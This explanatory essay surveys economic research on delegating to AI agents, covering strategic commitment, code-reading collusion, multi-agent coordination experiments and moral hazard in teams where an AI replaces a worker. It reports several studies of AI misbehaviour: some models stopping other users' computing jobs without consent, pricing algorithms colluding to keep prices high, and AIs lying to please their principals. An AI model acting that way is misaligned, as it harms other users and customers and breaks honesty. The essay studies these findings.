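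Capability would be hard to measure in practice. In further simulations, Sourbut and colleagues could estimate alignment much more accurately than capability, because judging how well an AI has done requires knowing what else it could have achieved. Someone would also have to observe the AIs acting both alone and together.

Each principal in the model has exactly one AI and cannot act itself. A bank, for example, cannot veto a loan, check its AI's work or switch the AI off. Sourbut and colleagues leave such cases for later work. They also take the AIs' objectives as given, whereas real principals can often choose them.

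### Choosing what the delegate wants

A principal may do better with a delegate that does not share its preferences. Thomas Schelling made this point about bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A buyer known to be desperate for a deal will pay a lot, but the buyer can send someone prepared to walk away. Hadfield and Koh point out that the practical limits on the preferences a principal can induce in a delegate are less severe for AIs than for humans.

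If every principal commits its AI to a tough demand, they may all get nothing. Suppose two principals are dividing 100, and one tells its AI to accept no less than 70. If the other side knows this, it does best to take 30. If both principals give that instruction, there is no deal and both get nothing. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom of this kind.

John Vickers (1985) and then Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) applied Schelling's idea to competing firms whose owners decide how to reward their managers. Suppose that two firms sell the same product and choose how much to produce, q₁ and q₂. The price exceeds the cost of a unit by 1 − q₁ − q₂, so the first firm's profit is

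q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂).

If both delegates maximize profit, each produces 1/3 and each firm earns 1/9, or 0.111.

Now let the first owner tell its AI to count every unit sold as worth an extra s₁, and let the second owner choose s₂ in the same way. The first AI then produces (1 + s₁ − q₂)/2. It produces more than profit alone would justify, and the other AI cuts back in response. Solving for both quantities gives the first owner a profit of

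(1 + 2s₁ − s₂)(1 − s₁ − s₂)/9,

which is highest when s₁ = (1 − s₂)/4. The second owner has the same rule, so both choose 0.2. These are the first owner's profits:

| | Rival rewards only profit | Rival adds 0.2 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only profit | 0.111 | 0.071 |
| Add 0.2 per unit | 0.124 | 0.080 |

Each owner does better by rewarding sales, whatever the rival does, but when both do it, each firm produces 0.4 and earns 0.080. The owners' choice of goals for their delegates is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, even though both delegates do what they were told.

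Customers benefit because output rises from 0.667 to 0.8 and the price falls. Their gain of 0.098 is larger than the owners' combined loss of 0.062, so total welfare rises even though the principals' welfare falls.

The result reverses when firms compete by setting prices for similar but not identical products, because one firm's higher price makes it profitable for the other to raise its own. Owners then want delegates who care less about sales. If each firm sells 1 − p + r/2 units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's, and production costs nothing, profit-maximizing delegates earn each owner 0.444. If both owners choose the best penalty on sales, each earns 0.463, and customers pay about 9% more.

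### Secret and visible instructions

All of this depends on the rival knowing the instructions. In the example where firms choose quantities, the extra reward helps the first owner only because the second AI produces less in response, and it cannot respond to a reward it doesn't know about.

Suppose both owners have announced the 0.2 reward, but either can secretly remove it. If the rival produces 0.4, the most profitable quantity is 0.3, which earns 0.090 instead of 0.080. Each owner would therefore go back to rewarding only profit, and the rival can work this out, so neither announcement is credible. Both firms end up producing 1/3 and earning 0.111, so the owners are better off when neither can see the other's instructions.

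A firm can rarely prove what it has promised its manager, because the manager and owner might have a private agreement. AI instructions could be easier to verify if the owner let rivals inspect them and could show that the inspected AI was the one in use. In this example, verification would make the announced rewards credible and bring profits back down to 0.080. Inspection would not make the rewards credible if the AI did not follow its instructions.

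However, Hadfield and Koh describe work by Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) showing that programs that can read each other's code can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In the quantity example, each owner could deploy an AI with the rule "produce 0.25 if the other AI has this same code, and 1/3 otherwise". Both would produce 0.25 and earn 0.125. An owner who used any other code would face a rival producing 1/3 and could earn at most 0.111.

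The owners would gain from this at their customers' expense, since the two firms would together produce and charge what a monopolist would. AIs may be able to do something similar without reading each other's code. Hadfield and Koh cite simulations in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high over repeated play, and evidence of the same problem in Germany's retail petrol market after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. These AIs have high collective capability by Sourbut and colleagues' measures, but that capability benefits only the people they represent.

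### How people treat someone else's AI

The models above assume that players respond only to payoffs and to what they expect others to choose. People may also respond to whether they are dealing with an AI, even when a person will bear the consequences.

In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) had 2,905 people play five two-player games that tested fairness, trust, cooperation and coordination. In each pair, ChatGPT could decide for one player, who still received the payoff. In some treatments the AI took over at random, and in others that player chose whether to delegate. The other player sometimes knew when the AI was deciding and sometimes did not.

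In the random treatment, people scored 0.69 on a combined measure of how far their choices supported good joint outcomes when they knew they were dealing with a person, and 0.65 when they knew it was the AI. With the AI, they offered less in a game about dividing money, trusted less, and coordinated worse. Across all the treatments where people knew which they were facing, Dvorak and colleagues estimate that the choices people made when facing the AI reduced average payoffs by 6%, ranging from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the division game. Adjusting the AI to match its principal's stated preferences made no difference.

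When people did not know whether a person or the AI was deciding, the measure was 0.71, not significantly different from the result when they knew it was a person. People also delegated slightly more often when the other player would not know, in 42% of decisions compared with 38%. This complicates the case for requiring AIs to identify themselves, since disclosure had a downside in these games. The experiment does not show that secrecy would be better in general, because people played for small stakes and could not find out later that they had been dealing with an AI. Attitudes to AI may also have changed since.

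Delegating can also change what principals ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people instruct machines to do tasks where cheating paid. People asked for more cheating when they could get it without telling the machine exactly what to do. A principal who sets a broad goal, such as making as much money as possible, can benefit from a lie without asking for one. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Han, Leibo and colleagues expect more delegation to increase dishonesty, partly because developers design AIs to please their users. An AI that lies when its principal wants it to would count as perfectly aligned by the measures above.

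### Bargaining with an AI's help

An AI acting for one person can also benefit the people it deals with. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different, private amount to each person, so a trade could make both sides better off. Every group played three games, each with the same AI in a different role. As an advisor it suggested a move, as a coach it commented on the player's plan, and as a delegate it moved for the player, who could not change its decision. Players could also ignore the AI on any turn.

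The table shows how much access to each role changed a group's gains, as a share of the largest possible gains. The baseline is the 0.537 share reached by groups without AI in an earlier experiment.

| AI's role | Change in group gains | Players who would choose it next time |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.006 | 44% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 19% |

The other 21% wanted no AI. People preferred to keep control, although only the delegate seemed to help their group much. That gain is uncertain because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the three comparisons (p = 0.10). The estimate is also probably too high, because groups reached 0.595, a gain of 0.058, when the AI played all three seats in simulations, and people with access to the delegate used it for only about half their offers.

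Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call a human filter. Accepted offers made with the AI's help created more value than accepted offers people made alone, but people often changed or ignored its advice. Of the players who asked the advisor for an offer, 29% changed it before sending it, and they reduced the size of the trade more often than they increased it. Only about 30% of players changed their offer after hearing from the coach.

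Zhu and colleagues' figures only partly support this explanation. Accepted offers made with the AI's help were about as common in the advisor games as in the delegate games, and almost as valuable (3.20 versus 3.29). The offers people made without help differed more, creating 2.68 in the advisor games and 3.11 in the delegate games. People may have copied the larger trades that the delegate proposed. They also raise the possibility that better bargainers chose to play for themselves when the alternative was handing over the move completely.

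The delegate showed no sign of exploiting people who did not use it. In the delegate games, players who made all their own offers gained slightly more on average (0.218) than those who used the AI (0.201). Chip trading leaves a lot of room for mutual gain, though, so an equally capable AI might be less welcome to the other side in a negotiation over a single price.

### One AI each, or one for everyone?

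When every user has a separate AI, the AIs have to coordinate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) uses five recent models and 77 scenarios to compare teams in which each user has their own AI with a single AI that serves everyone.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers each wanted a change merged before a release deadline, but there was not time for all of them. A third was a fully booked clinic where an urgent patient could be seen only if someone moved a routine appointment. These are the results for two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, when the separate AIs could send each other messages:

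| | Opus 5, one AI for everyone | Opus 5, one AI each | Sonnet 5, one AI for everyone | Sonnet 5, one AI each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The clinic row shows the percentage of urgent patients whom the AIs booked in time while also rebooking the person displaced.

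Larger teams did worse at sharing the computing budget, partly because many of the AIs did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 AIs, the share of Sonnet 5 AIs that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. This resembles free riding in a human team, except that an AI has no effort to save. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no AI took responsibility for deciding whose jobs mattered most. When they added a lead AI and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 did better than a single AI.

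AIs built on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a high group score doesn't rule out behaviour that users would object to.

Communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams that could not message each other did better than those that could (81% against 70% in matched runs), though the teams without messaging could still share information through patients' notes. In the harder scenarios, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases that the Opus 5 teams missed there, at least one AI had all the facts by the end, but none booked the patient. Telling the AIs not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers and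 to book before ending a call raised the overall success rate from 71% to 95%. Paliskara and colleagues tested these instructions on the teams, and a single AI might improve with them too.

In a fourth setting, groups placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one person had a special request, such as paying more than an equal share so that others could pay less. The single AI honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In the teams, someone nearly always sent the request to the AI that completed the order, but that AI received it in time in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues then repeated the Claude runs that had failed. When the software prevented an AI from completing an order until it had read its messages, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without that change.

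This fix did not change what any user wanted, so conflicting preferences cannot explain the whole gap. Much of it seems to come from a lack of collective capability. The single AI also has an advantage that real groups may not be able to copy, because everyone must trust it with their request and accept how it settles conflicts, which two competing banks, for example, are unlikely to do.

### When delegating helps a group cooperate

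Delegating can help because it fixes a plan before anyone can abandon it. In a collective-risk game, a group must contribute enough over several rounds to reach a target, or its members will probably lose what they have kept. Suppose six people start with 40 each, the target is 120, and missing it means a 90% chance of losing everything they have left. If the other five give 20 each, the sixth keeps 20 by doing the same, but only 4 on average by giving nothing. If the other five give nothing, the sixth cannot reach the target alone and should give nothing too. People who intend to contribute may therefore stop if the others give little in the first round, while a delegate with fixed instructions to contribute will continue.

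Experiments support this. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues found that groups succeeded more often when people acted through an artificial delegate. Han and colleagues report that this held whether people picked a ready-made delegate or programmed their own. They interpret delegation as a commitment that keeps people from reacting emotionally to others' moves during the game. When people could revise their delegate's program between games, they still aimed for the group's target, and a bad first game discouraged them less than it discouraged people who played for themselves.

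Committing to a plan had the opposite effect on the two owners in the quantity example. An owner gains by committing to sell more because the rival then sells less, so each owner's best commitment hurts the other. In the collective-risk game, by contrast, a commitment to give a fair share makes it worthwhile for others to give theirs. Whether delegation helps a group depends largely on which kind of commitment its members would choose and on whether their cooperation harms outsiders, such as customers.

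Others must also be able to see or predict the commitment. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, players might know that an AI was deciding but could not see what it would do, so they had no commitment to rely on and had a reason to treat the other side less generously.

An AI delegate that promises to cooperate whatever happens risks being exploited. Han and colleagues review experiments in which people cooperated less with AIs than with other people and were willing to exploit the AIs. They also review a model in which people become less cooperative when they find the AIs cooperative enough. An AI that cooperates only with those who do the same would be harder to exploit, but more likely to stop cooperating after a bad first round.

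Groups may also succeed without sharing the benefits fairly. In the collective-risk experiments, some people ended up with much more than others, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play the game themselves.

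## Team production: shared output and hidden effort

A large loan may need one person to check the borrower's accounts, another to value the collateral and a third to draft the contract. If the loan goes bad, the bank may never learn which of them was careless. Economists had studied such team production for decades before anyone considered giving one of those jobs to an AI.

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described the problem in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). In their example, two men lift heavy cargo into trucks. No one can tell from the total weight loaded in a day how much each man contributed, so each can ease off and let the other bear part of the loss. Alchian and Demsetz argue that the team does better if one person specializes in watching the others. Since the monitor might slack off too, they would let the monitor decide who stays on the team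 and keep whatever is left after everyone else is paid. In their view, the owner of an ordinary firm has this role.

A monitor has to be able to recognize effort. Alchian and Demsetz accept that this is easier with dock workers than with a lawyer preparing a case, who may look much the same whether thinking hard or daydreaming. When watching people reveals little, a team has to rely on how it divides its output.

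### Dividing the output

Suppose three workers each choose an effort e, which costs that worker e²/2, and the team's output is e₁ + e₂ + e₃. The marginal product of each worker's effort is 1 and its marginal cost is e, so the efficient effort is 1 for each worker. Output is then 3, the total cost of effort is 1.5, and the surplus is 1.5.

If the workers share the output equally, each of them receives only a third of what their own effort adds. They therefore stop at an effort of 1/3. Output falls to 1 and the surplus to

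1 − 3 × (1/3)²/2 = 0.83.

Each worker ends up with 0.28 instead of 0.50. All three would be better off if everyone worked harder, but none gains by working harder alone. A monitor who could get full effort from everyone would be worth up to 0.67 to this team.

Unequal shares don't help. A worker with share s exerts effort s, so total output is 1 however the team divides it, and the cost of producing it is lowest when the shares are equal. Hiring more people doesn't raise output either. A team of ten with equal shares produces 1 in total, the same as one person who works alone and keeps everything.

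In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) gave five AI models a similar choice between their own reward and the team's. Three of them switched at close to the share the theory predicts.

### Why no sharing rule works

Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), which is separate from his theory of delegation, proved that efficient effort cannot be an equilibrium under any rule that always divides exactly the team's output among its members. This holds for unequal as well as equal shares, however complicated the rule is, and even if it fines some members to pay others.

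*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof by adding up the penalties needed to deter shirking. In the example, suppose all three workers plan an effort of 1, and one of them cuts it to 0.9. Output falls from 3 to 2.9, and the shirker saves (1 − 0.81)/2 = 0.095. To prevent this, the rule must pay that worker at least 0.095 less when output is 2.9 than when it is 3. But an output of 2.9 doesn't show who shirked, so to deter all three workers, the rule must cut each one's pay by at least 0.095, or at least 0.285 in total. The team has only 0.1 less to share out, so at least one worker's pay falls by less than 0.095, and that worker would gain by shirking.

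The same thing happens in any team of n people. At the efficient level, a little more effort costs a worker as much as it adds to output, so a small cut in effort that lowers output by ε saves the shirker about ε. To deter every worker, the penalties must add up to about nε, but output falls by only ε.

A quicker argument is that each worker will make the efficient effort only if they receive all of any extra output, which is impossible for more than one worker at a time. Border points out that this argument covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output. The longer proof also covers rules under which pay jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target.

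### Bringing in an outsider

The proof no longer applies if the team can give up some of its output. Suppose each worker receives 1 if output is at least 3. If output is lower, the workers receive nothing and an outsider takes everything. When the other two make an effort of 1, a worker who does the same gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A worker who makes less effort is paid nothing, and making more effort brings no extra pay. The workers then reach the efficient surplus and keep all of it.

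This gives the owner of a firm a different role from the one Alchian and Demsetz described. The owner needs to see only the total output and to be able to withhold it.

One difficulty is that the workers will want to change the contract after a failure. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) notes that if output falls even slightly short, they would all rather cancel the contract and share what they have made. An outsider who is due to receive the output will refuse, but also gains when the team fails. If one worker stops at 0.99, the outsider collects 2.99 instead of nothing. The outsider could bribe that worker with 1.5 and both would be better off, while the other two workers would have made a full effort for no pay. *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (Eswaran and Kotwal, 1984) argues that this second moral hazard helps explain why firms more often supervise workers than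 withhold output, even though only supervision uses up resources.

The contract can also lead to other equilibria, as Rasmusen points out. If nobody else works, a single worker would need an effort of 3, at a cost of 4.5, to earn a payment of 1, so all three doing nothing is an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, one worker makes an effort of 0.2 and the other two make an effort of 1.4 each, because they would rather bear a cost of 0.98 than lose a payment of 1. And if output depended partly on luck, three workers who had all done their share would sometimes get nothing.

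Baliga and Sjöström's *Contracting with Third Parties* is more optimistic, finding that a third party can make efficient effort possible in teams. Its contract punishes people with fines that only move money from one person to another, so the parties as a group gain nothing by cancelling them.

### Doing without an outsider

A team that keeps working together may not need an outsider. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) describes repeated work as the other standard remedy when hidden effort is the only problem. Suppose the three workers share output equally and agree to make an effort of 1. If output ever falls short, everyone goes back to an effort of 1/3 for good, so nobody needs to know who shirked. A worker who breaks the agreement gets 0.72 once instead of 0.50, then 0.28 instead of 0.50 in every later round. The one-time gain and each later loss are both 0.22, so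 the agreement holds as long as the chance of another round is always at least one half.

A team may face hidden information as well as hidden effort. When each rider on a cycling team knows much more about their own condition than their teammates do, the team can waste a day's work supporting a leader who is out of form.

Holmström's result also assumes that workers don't mind risk. Rasmusen shows that a team whose members dislike risk enough, or can pay large enough fines, can reach efficient effort while sharing out everything it produces. Under what he calls a massacre contract, if output is too low, one worker chosen at random receives all of it plus a fine from each of the others. To someone indifferent to risk, this lottery is worth the same as an equal share of the output, so it deters nobody. But a worker who dislikes risk enough will make the full effort to avoid it. Rasmusen proves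 that if any rule of this kind can work, the massacre contract can. However, the workers would prefer to call off the lottery beforehand, so the draw has to happen automatically.

Better information can also help. *How to share it out* (2017) finds that a team can divide its whole output and still get efficient effort if it can base pay on a ranking of who worked hardest, even an imprecise one. In the example, equal shares provide a third of the incentive each worker needs, so a prize for ranking high, paid for by the other workers, would have to provide the rest. *Joint Production in Teams* finds that a suitable rule for sharing output almost always exists if the output has enough separate dimensions. Two dimensions are enough for three workers who each choose one level of effort.

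### When workers can see one another

Colleagues often know who is working even when their employer doesn't. *Transparency and incentives among peers* (Winter, 2010) studies how an employer can benefit from this peer monitoring without learning what the workers have seen.

Suppose the bank's large loan has three steps, each done by a different worker. A step goes right for certain if its worker makes an effort, and half the time otherwise. Making an effort costs the worker 1. The loan succeeds only if all three steps go right, so its chance of success is 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 when zero, one, two or three workers make an effort. The bank sees only whether the loan succeeds. It pays each worker an agreed wage if the loan succeeds and nothing otherwise, and it wants to get all three to make an effort for the lowest total pay.

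If the workers can't see one another, a single shirker lowers the chance of success from 1 to 0.5. A worker with wage w makes an effort if w − 1 is at least 0.5w, so the bank must pay each worker 2. The total is 6, of which 3 covers the cost of effort and 3 is rent.

Now suppose they work in order, and each sees whether the previous worker made an effort. Each of them works if the previous one did and shirks otherwise. Let n be the number of workers, c the cost of effort, and p_k the chance of success when k of them make an effort. If worker i shirks, the i − 1 people before have already worked and everyone after will shirk, so the chance of success falls to p_(i−1). Worker i will therefore make an effort if

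p_n w − c ≥ p_(i−1) w,

and the lowest wage that achieves this is

w_i = c / (p_n − p_(i−1)).

For the three workers, that gives

1/(1 − 0.125) = 1.14, 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33, and 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

The total is 4.48 instead of 6, and the rent falls from 3 to 1.48.

*Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) uses this model to study what happens when an AI takes one worker's place. It calls the spread of shirking a domino effect. Shirking spreads even if nobody is angry with the shirker or wants to punish anyone, because one person's effort is worth less once someone else has shirked. If the third worker sees the second shirk, making an effort can raise the chance of success only from 0.25 to 0.5. With a wage of 2, that is worth 0.5, which is less than the effort costs. The second worker would also shirk after seeing the first do so, because the chance of success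 would then be at most 0.5, which is too low to justify the effort for a wage of 1.33.

The threat costs the bank very little, because the bank doesn't pay for supervision and nobody carries out the threat as long as everyone works. But the first worker will accept a lower wage, knowing that shirking would cut the chance of being paid to one in eight, compared with one in two if nobody were watching.

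The last worker earns the most because no later worker can react if they shirk. All three jobs take the same effort and matter equally to the loan, but shirking in the last one lowers the chance of success only to 0.5. That is a weaker threat, so the bank has to pay the last worker more.

If all three workers would have worked without peer monitoring, the 1.52 it saves the bank comes entirely out of their pay, and welfare doesn't change. Peer monitoring can also make a project worth doing. Suppose a successful loan is worth 6 to the bank. Without peer monitoring, the wages needed to get everyone to work would use up all 6, so the bank would do better to offer no wages and take a one-in-eight chance of success, worth 0.75. With peer monitoring, it can pay 4.48 and keep 1.52, and welfare rises from 0.75 to 3.

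The rent exists because pay can't be negative, as with the employee who checks an AI's work. If the bank could pay each worker 1 for a success and fine each worker 1 for a failure, all three would work for a total of 3 even if they couldn't see each other, so peer monitoring would save the bank nothing.

### Who should see whom

An employer can often influence what workers see, through office layout or the order of tasks. With the same three workers, the lowest wages that keep everyone working are:

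| Who sees whose effort | First worker | Second worker | Third worker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees anyone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Second sees first | 1.33 | 2 | 2 | 5.33 |
| Second and third see first | 1.14 | 2 | 2 | 5.14 |
| Third sees first and second | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2 | 4.67 |
| Each sees the one before | 1.14 | 1.33 | 2 | 4.48 |

In an earlier version of the paper, *Co-location and Incentives* (2006), Winter proves that the last arrangement, a chain, is always at least as cheap as any other, and that letting no worker see another is the most expensive. Letting the third worker in a chain also see the first would save nothing more, because if the first shirks, the second will too, and the third will see that.

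Observation helps even when it is uncertain. If each worker has an independent 50% chance of seeing what each earlier worker did, the wages add up to about 4.96, so the bank still gets about two-thirds of the saving. But what workers do see must be accurate. If the third worker in the chain wrongly believed that the second had shirked, the third would shirk as well, and a loan that should have succeeded would fail half the time.

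The tasks must also be complements, meaning that one person's effort adds more when the others work too. Suppose the chance of success is 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1 with zero, one, two or three efforts. The bank would have to pay each worker 5 if they couldn't see each other, because a single shirker lowers the chance of success by only 0.2. A worker who earns 5 and sees one colleague shirk can raise the chance of success by 0.3, which is worth 1.5, and so will work. Earlier workers know this, so they have no reason to fear that shirking will spread. Winter shows that with such tasks, peer monitoring doesn't lower the wages the bank must pay, unless workers believe threats that nobody would want to carry out.

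It therefore matters which people work near one another. Winter imagines nine workers making turkey sandwiches. Three cut bread, three spread mayonnaise and three slice turkey. If workers can see only their own team, he would give each team one worker from each task instead of grouping the three bread cutters, because a sandwich needs all three steps, whereas one bread cutter can partly make up for another.

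As evidence, Winter cites a 2002 study by Teasley and colleagues, who found that software teams working in one room were about twice as productive as similar teams in separate offices. That fits the theory, but people in one room can also ask questions and solve problems together more easily, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference came from seeing one another work.

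## Replacing a team member with AI

The bank could give one of the three steps in its large loan to an AI. Cheng and colleagues work out which step it should choose and how that affects everyone's pay. In their model, the AI's only advantage over a person is that it never shirks (the next section compares this assumption with the evidence). It does a step exactly as well as a worker who makes an effort, and using it costs the bank 1, the same as a worker's cost of effort. The bank has only enough AI for one step per loan.

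The bank announces how often it will use the AI for each step, but not whether or where it has used the AI on a particular loan. Workers can see whether the previous step is finished, but not whether a coworker or the AI finished it.

In this model, the bank can save only on rent. With peer monitoring, three human workers earn 1.14, 1.33 and 2, and 1.48 of the total is rent. Replacing the last worker with an AI, which needs no rent, saves 1, but most of that saving goes to higher wages for the first two workers. They accept low wages only when their own shirking would lead others to shirk, and an AI doesn't copy a shirker.

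### How the AI changes wages

Let x_k be the probability that the AI does step k, and let s_i be the chance that the loan succeeds if worker i shirks. As before, the lowest wage that keeps worker i working is

w_i = c / (p_n − s_i).

In the all-human chain, s_i is p_(i−1). An AI later in the chain stops the shirking from spreading. It does its own step whatever came before, and the next worker sees a finished step and works too. If the AI is at step k, only the k − i people from worker i up to the AI shirk, and the chance of success is p_(n−k+i). A worker who is on the job knows that the AI hasn't taken that job, so worker i puts the chance of an AI at step k at x_k/(1 − x_i). Putting these together,

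s_i = p_(i−1) + Σ [x_k/(1 − x_i)] (p_(n−k+i) − p_(i−1)),

where the sum covers every step k after i. An AI earlier in the chain makes no difference to worker i's wage.

Suppose the AI always does the middle step. If the first worker shirks, the AI and the last worker still do their steps, so the loan succeeds half the time instead of one time in eight. The first worker's wage then has to be 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The same calculation gives the other rows:

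| Whom the AI replaces | First wage | Middle wage | Last wage | Cost of AI | Bank's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.14 | 1.33 | 2 | 0 | 4.48 |
| First worker | – | 1.33 | 2 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Middle worker | 2 | – | 2 | 1 | 5.00 |
| Last worker | 1.33 | 2 | – | 1 | 4.33 |
| First on 45% of loans, last on 55% | 1.33 | 1.63 | 2 | 1 | 4.27 |

(The last row counts each wage only on the loans where that worker is on the job.)

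Replacing the first worker saves the bank her rent of 0.14 and raises nobody else's pay, because she wasn't watching anyone. Replacing the last worker saves a rent of 1, but the other two wages rise by 0.19 and 0.67, so the net saving is again 0.14. Replacing the middle worker breaks the chain in two and leaves the bank worse off than having no AI.

### Three effects of replacing someone more often

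Cheng and colleagues separate three effects of raising the chance that the AI replaces a particular worker. First, the bank saves that worker's rent more often. Second, workers earlier in the chain need higher wages, because their shirking is now less likely to spread through the rest of the chain. Third, that worker may also need a higher wage when she is on the job, because the AI is then more likely to be doing someone else's step.

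Suppose the bank goes from using no AI to using one for the last step on 10% of loans. The bank saves 0.10 in rent, but the first worker's wage rises by 0.02 and the middle worker's by 0.05, so its net saving is about 0.04. The last worker's wage stays at 2 because nobody comes after her.

The third effect appears when the AI might replace either of two people. If the AI does the last step on half of all loans and is otherwise idle, the first worker's wage is 1.23. If the bank also uses the AI for the first step on the other half, the first worker can work out that whenever she is working, the AI will do the last step, and her wage rises to 1.33. The bank saves 0.23 on half the loans and pays 0.10 more on the other half, so it still gains about 0.06 per loan.

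### Why the bank randomizes

The random plan costs less than always replacing the same person because the middle worker doesn't know which step the AI has. She would work for 1.33 if she knew it had the first step, but would need 2 if she knew it had the last. When the two are equally likely, those wages average 1.67.

When she can't tell, she expects the loan to succeed 37.5% of the time if she shirks, halfway between 25% and 50%. Her wage is then 1/(1 − 0.375) = 1.60. The bank saves 0.07 because the wage she needs rises faster and faster as her shirking does less harm, so the wage for the average case is lower than the average of the two wages.

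The bank doesn't need to get the split exactly right. An even split costs 4.267 and the best one costs 4.266. If each shirker multiplies the chance of success by r, the best probability of replacing the first worker is

(√(1 + r) − 1)/r,

which is 45% here, where r is one half, and is always between 41% and 50%.

In longer chains, too, randomizing beats always replacing the same person. Cheng and colleagues describe the worker the bank never replaces as the middle one, but their proof covers chains of any length, in which that worker is the next-to-last.

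### Who gains and who loses

These are the payoffs per loan, counting a worker whom the AI has replaced as getting 0:

| | No AI | Best random plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | 0.14 | 0.18 | +0.04 |
| Middle worker | 0.33 | 0.63 | +0.30 |
| Last worker | 1.00 | 0.45 | −0.55 |
| All three workers | 1.48 | 1.27 | −0.21 |

The bank's expected cost falls by 0.21, and the workers lose the same amount. Total welfare doesn't change, because every loan still succeeds and every step still costs 1, whoever does it.

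The gap between the highest and lowest wage narrows from 0.86 to 0.67. The AI makes shirking less harmful for the first two workers, so the bank must pay them more, while the last worker's wage stays the same. The gap shrinks less when the tasks depend more on one another, by 8% with r at 0.1 compared with 25% with r at 0.9.

Wages alone overstate how well the workers do. No wage falls and two rise, but the total the bank pays its workers drops from 4.48 to 3.27 per loan because they do fewer steps. The last worker still has the highest wage but is no longer the best off. The first worker gains in this example, but she would lose if r were above about 0.75, because her higher wage would not make up for the loans she missed.

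Cheng and colleagues find the random plan somewhat reassuring because it reduces how often people work instead of eliminating anyone's job. Whether it spares jobs depends on how the bank carries it out. A bank that makes thousands of loans could use a human as the last worker on 45% of them by giving each of its current staff fewer loans, or by keeping 45% of the staff on full time and laying off the rest. The two options are equivalent in the model.

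### When the bank leaves the AI idle

In the main example, the bank uses the AI on every loan. It would sometimes leave it idle if

p₁² > p₀p₃.

This means that the first person's effort multiplies the chance of success by more than the other two people's efforts do together. In the main example, however, the first person's effort doubles the chance, and the other two people's efforts together quadruple it.

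Suppose instead that the loan is certain to fail if all three shirk, and succeeds with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 1 if one, two or three make an effort. Without an AI, the first worker earns no rent, because she would get nothing if she shirked. The bank does best by using the AI for the last step on about 55% of loans and not at all on the rest, which costs 4.15. If it used the AI for the first step on those other loans, the first worker would know that the AI had the last step on every loan she still handled. Her wage would rise from 1.12 to 1.25, and the average cost of the first step would rise from 1.12 to 1.14.

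This result depends heavily on the assumption that the AI costs as much as a person's effort. If the AI cost less than about 0.94 per step, the bank in this example would use it on every loan.

### If workers can see the AI

In the main example, the bank could get about two-thirds of its gain without secrecy, saving 0.14 by openly replacing the first worker. Keeping the middle worker guessing saves another 0.07. If everyone can see where the AI is, the bank gains nothing by randomizing, and it has no reason to leave the AI idle unless the loan is certain to fail when everyone shirks. It still shouldn't replace the middle worker, because that would cost 5.00 instead of 4.33.

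Hiding an AI may be easy when work arrives as text. In an experiment by Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Cheng and colleagues, people working in groups could hardly tell AI members from human ones. They identified AI members as AI 30.8% of the time and mistook human members for AI 27.6% of the time. But people who watch one another because they share a room would notice a missing colleague. Cheng and colleagues suggest rotating people and AI across shifts, and mention grocery stores that have human guards by day and AI surveillance at night. Rotation wouldn't produce the extra 0.07, because everyone would know which shifts the AI works.

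Secrecy also gives the bank a reason to break its word about how often it replaces each worker. Once it has set the wages, it saves 1 each time it replaces the last worker but only 0.33 each time it replaces the first. By secretly replacing the last worker on every loan, it could save another 0.30. A middle worker who suspected this would want a wage of 2, and the bank's cost would go back to 4.33. The model assumes that the bank commits to the rates it announces, which rules this out. A real bank might publish yearly figures on how often the AI did each step, without listing the loans.

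### If the AI is cheaper, dearer or more plentiful

The AI's cost affects how much the bank uses it more than where the bank uses it. If the AI cost 0.5 per step, the bank would choose the same random plan and gain 0.71 per loan. The workers would still lose 0.21, but total welfare would rise by 0.5.

The bank may use an AI even when it costs more than a person's effort. At a cost of 1.2, the bank would replace the last worker with the AI on about 45% of loans and save 0.05 per loan, but total welfare would fall by 0.09. The bank over-delegates because it counts the rent it avoids as a saving, although that rent is only a transfer from the bank to the workers. The bank would give up the AI entirely only if it cost more than about 1.39.

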